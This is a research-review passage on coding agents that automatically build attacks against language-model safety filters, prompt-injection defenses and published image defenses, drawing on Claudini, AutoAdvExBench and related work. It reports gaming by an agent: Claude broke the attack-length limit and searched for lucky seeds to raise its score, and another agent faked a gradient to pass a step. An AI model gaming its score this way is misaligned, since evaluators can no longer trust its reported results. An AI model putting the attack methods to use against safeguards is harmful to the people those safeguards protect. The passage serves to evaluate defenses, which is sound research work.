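An agent that can write code can go beyond a fixed list of options. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 published algorithms for attacking language models, along with their results and a scoring script with a fixed compute budget. The agents proposed a new algorithm, ran it, looked at the score and tried again, usually without human help.

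The first test targeted a model that filters unsafe requests. The best published algorithm succeeded 48 percent of the time, and the best algorithms from two independent agent runs succeeded 75 and 80 percent. The second test targeted a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The best agent-made algorithms succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the best published one after automatic tuning.

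These results are strong, but they are weaker evidence that tailoring can be automated than they seem. The agents developed the algorithms for the second test on unrelated models and a different task, so they found a better general-purpose optimizer without studying the defense. In both tests, the researchers fixed the loss in advance, and the agents only improved how to minimize it. This mainly automates the fifth of the six themes from 2020, trying different ways of optimizing the loss.

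The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work. Claude Opus 4.6 got the loss down to 0.12 with the full library, but no lower than 2.12 when it started with only one published algorithm and internet access. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima. *Claudini* suggests that the setup may be partly responsible, since the agents had to run a whole attack to test each idea, whereas a researcher can look at intermediate results.

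Some agents gamed the score. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and started breaking the length limit on the attack text and searching for lucky random seeds. Its score on the training example improved a lot, but the gains didn't carry over to new examples. An agent attacking an image classifier could similarly exceed the perturbation budget, so it shouldn't be able to change the script that checks the budget.

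### Agents against published image defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the 2020 claim more directly by giving an agent a published defense and asking for adversarial examples. The benchmark includes 51 implementations of real defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, whose code is meant to be easy to analyze. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

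In the version published in July 2025, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37 percent of the real defenses (about 19 of 51) and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 and 79 percent, respectively. AI models have improved considerably since then, so agents can probably break at least this many now.

Even a perfect attacker wouldn't score 100 percent, because the benchmark includes several adversarially trained models. The robustly trained models in Bunzel's table keep, on average, well over half of their clean accuracy under attack, so such a model would count as unbroken no matter how good the attack was.

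The first version of the paper, from March 2025, is more useful for seeing where agents get stuck. It divides the work into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real code at the time, got this far:

| Step | Defenses completed, of 51 | Why the agent failed on others |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 | Complicated preprocessing code, or random outputs that made a correct solution look wrong |
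| Make the defense differentiable | 22 | A component with no obvious differentiable stand-in |
| Take one gradient step that helps the attack | 13 | A gradient that wasn't zero but was useless |
| Take many steps | 11 | Masked gradients that the agent didn't know how to repair |

The largest loss, 20 defenses, came before the attack started. Much of the work at that stage was ordinary software work. Sixteen of the defenses used the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

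The agent got a useful gradient for 13 of the 22 defenses that reached that step, or 59 percent, which is close to the 61 percent success rate for running the code. In one case, it wrapped the non-differentiable part of the defense in a function whose made-up gradient was the sum of the input pixels. This technically satisfied the second step but gave the attack no useful direction. Once a single attack step worked, repeating it was usually easy.

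The state of the code strongly affects how many defenses an agent can break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses but far fewer of the 51 real ones (the paper gives six in one place and nine in another). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the simplified defenses but did better than 3.5 on the real ones. The two sets don't contain the same defenses, so code quality doesn't explain the whole gap, but an agent that breaks 18 simplified defenses can clearly use some of the tactics.

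The individual results suggest that agents still lacked two tactics, rewriting the loss and replacing the component that blocks the attack. Agents reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 85 to 2 percent and also broke Mixup Inference. None broke the Max-Mahalanobis defense, the ensemble with error-correcting codes or the noisy ensemble of inner layers, all of which people had broken with these tactics. The four steps include neither tactic, so an agent that follows them may use a standard loss on a defense that needs a different one. Old or messy code may also explain some of these failures.

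Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that giving the agents the defense's paper didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse, probably because the agents got stuck before the description became useful. Even a paper describing a successful attack on the same defense didn't significantly help.

Dividing the work into steps did help. Without the steps, a model given the code and up to 30 chances to fix its errors broke at most three defenses. The step-by-step agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so an evaluator can afford to run one before attempting the attack by hand.

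### Defenses for language models

Tailored attacks also work on language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking twelve defenses with attacks tailored to them, most with success rates above 90 percent. Gradient-based attacks were unreliable on text, which, unlike an image, can't be changed by tiny amounts. But the agent-made algorithms in *Claudini* use gradients, so some of that unreliability may have come from poor optimizers.

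*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least survive attacks developed by agents. This is a sensible minimum, but surviving one particular automated attack may be very weak evidence of robustness. For example, *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents that use tools, tried an automated attack called AutoDojo on one benchmark. The attack did hardly better than the benchmark's original attacks, so the paper left it out of the reported stress tests and said that this setting would need a different attack strategy.
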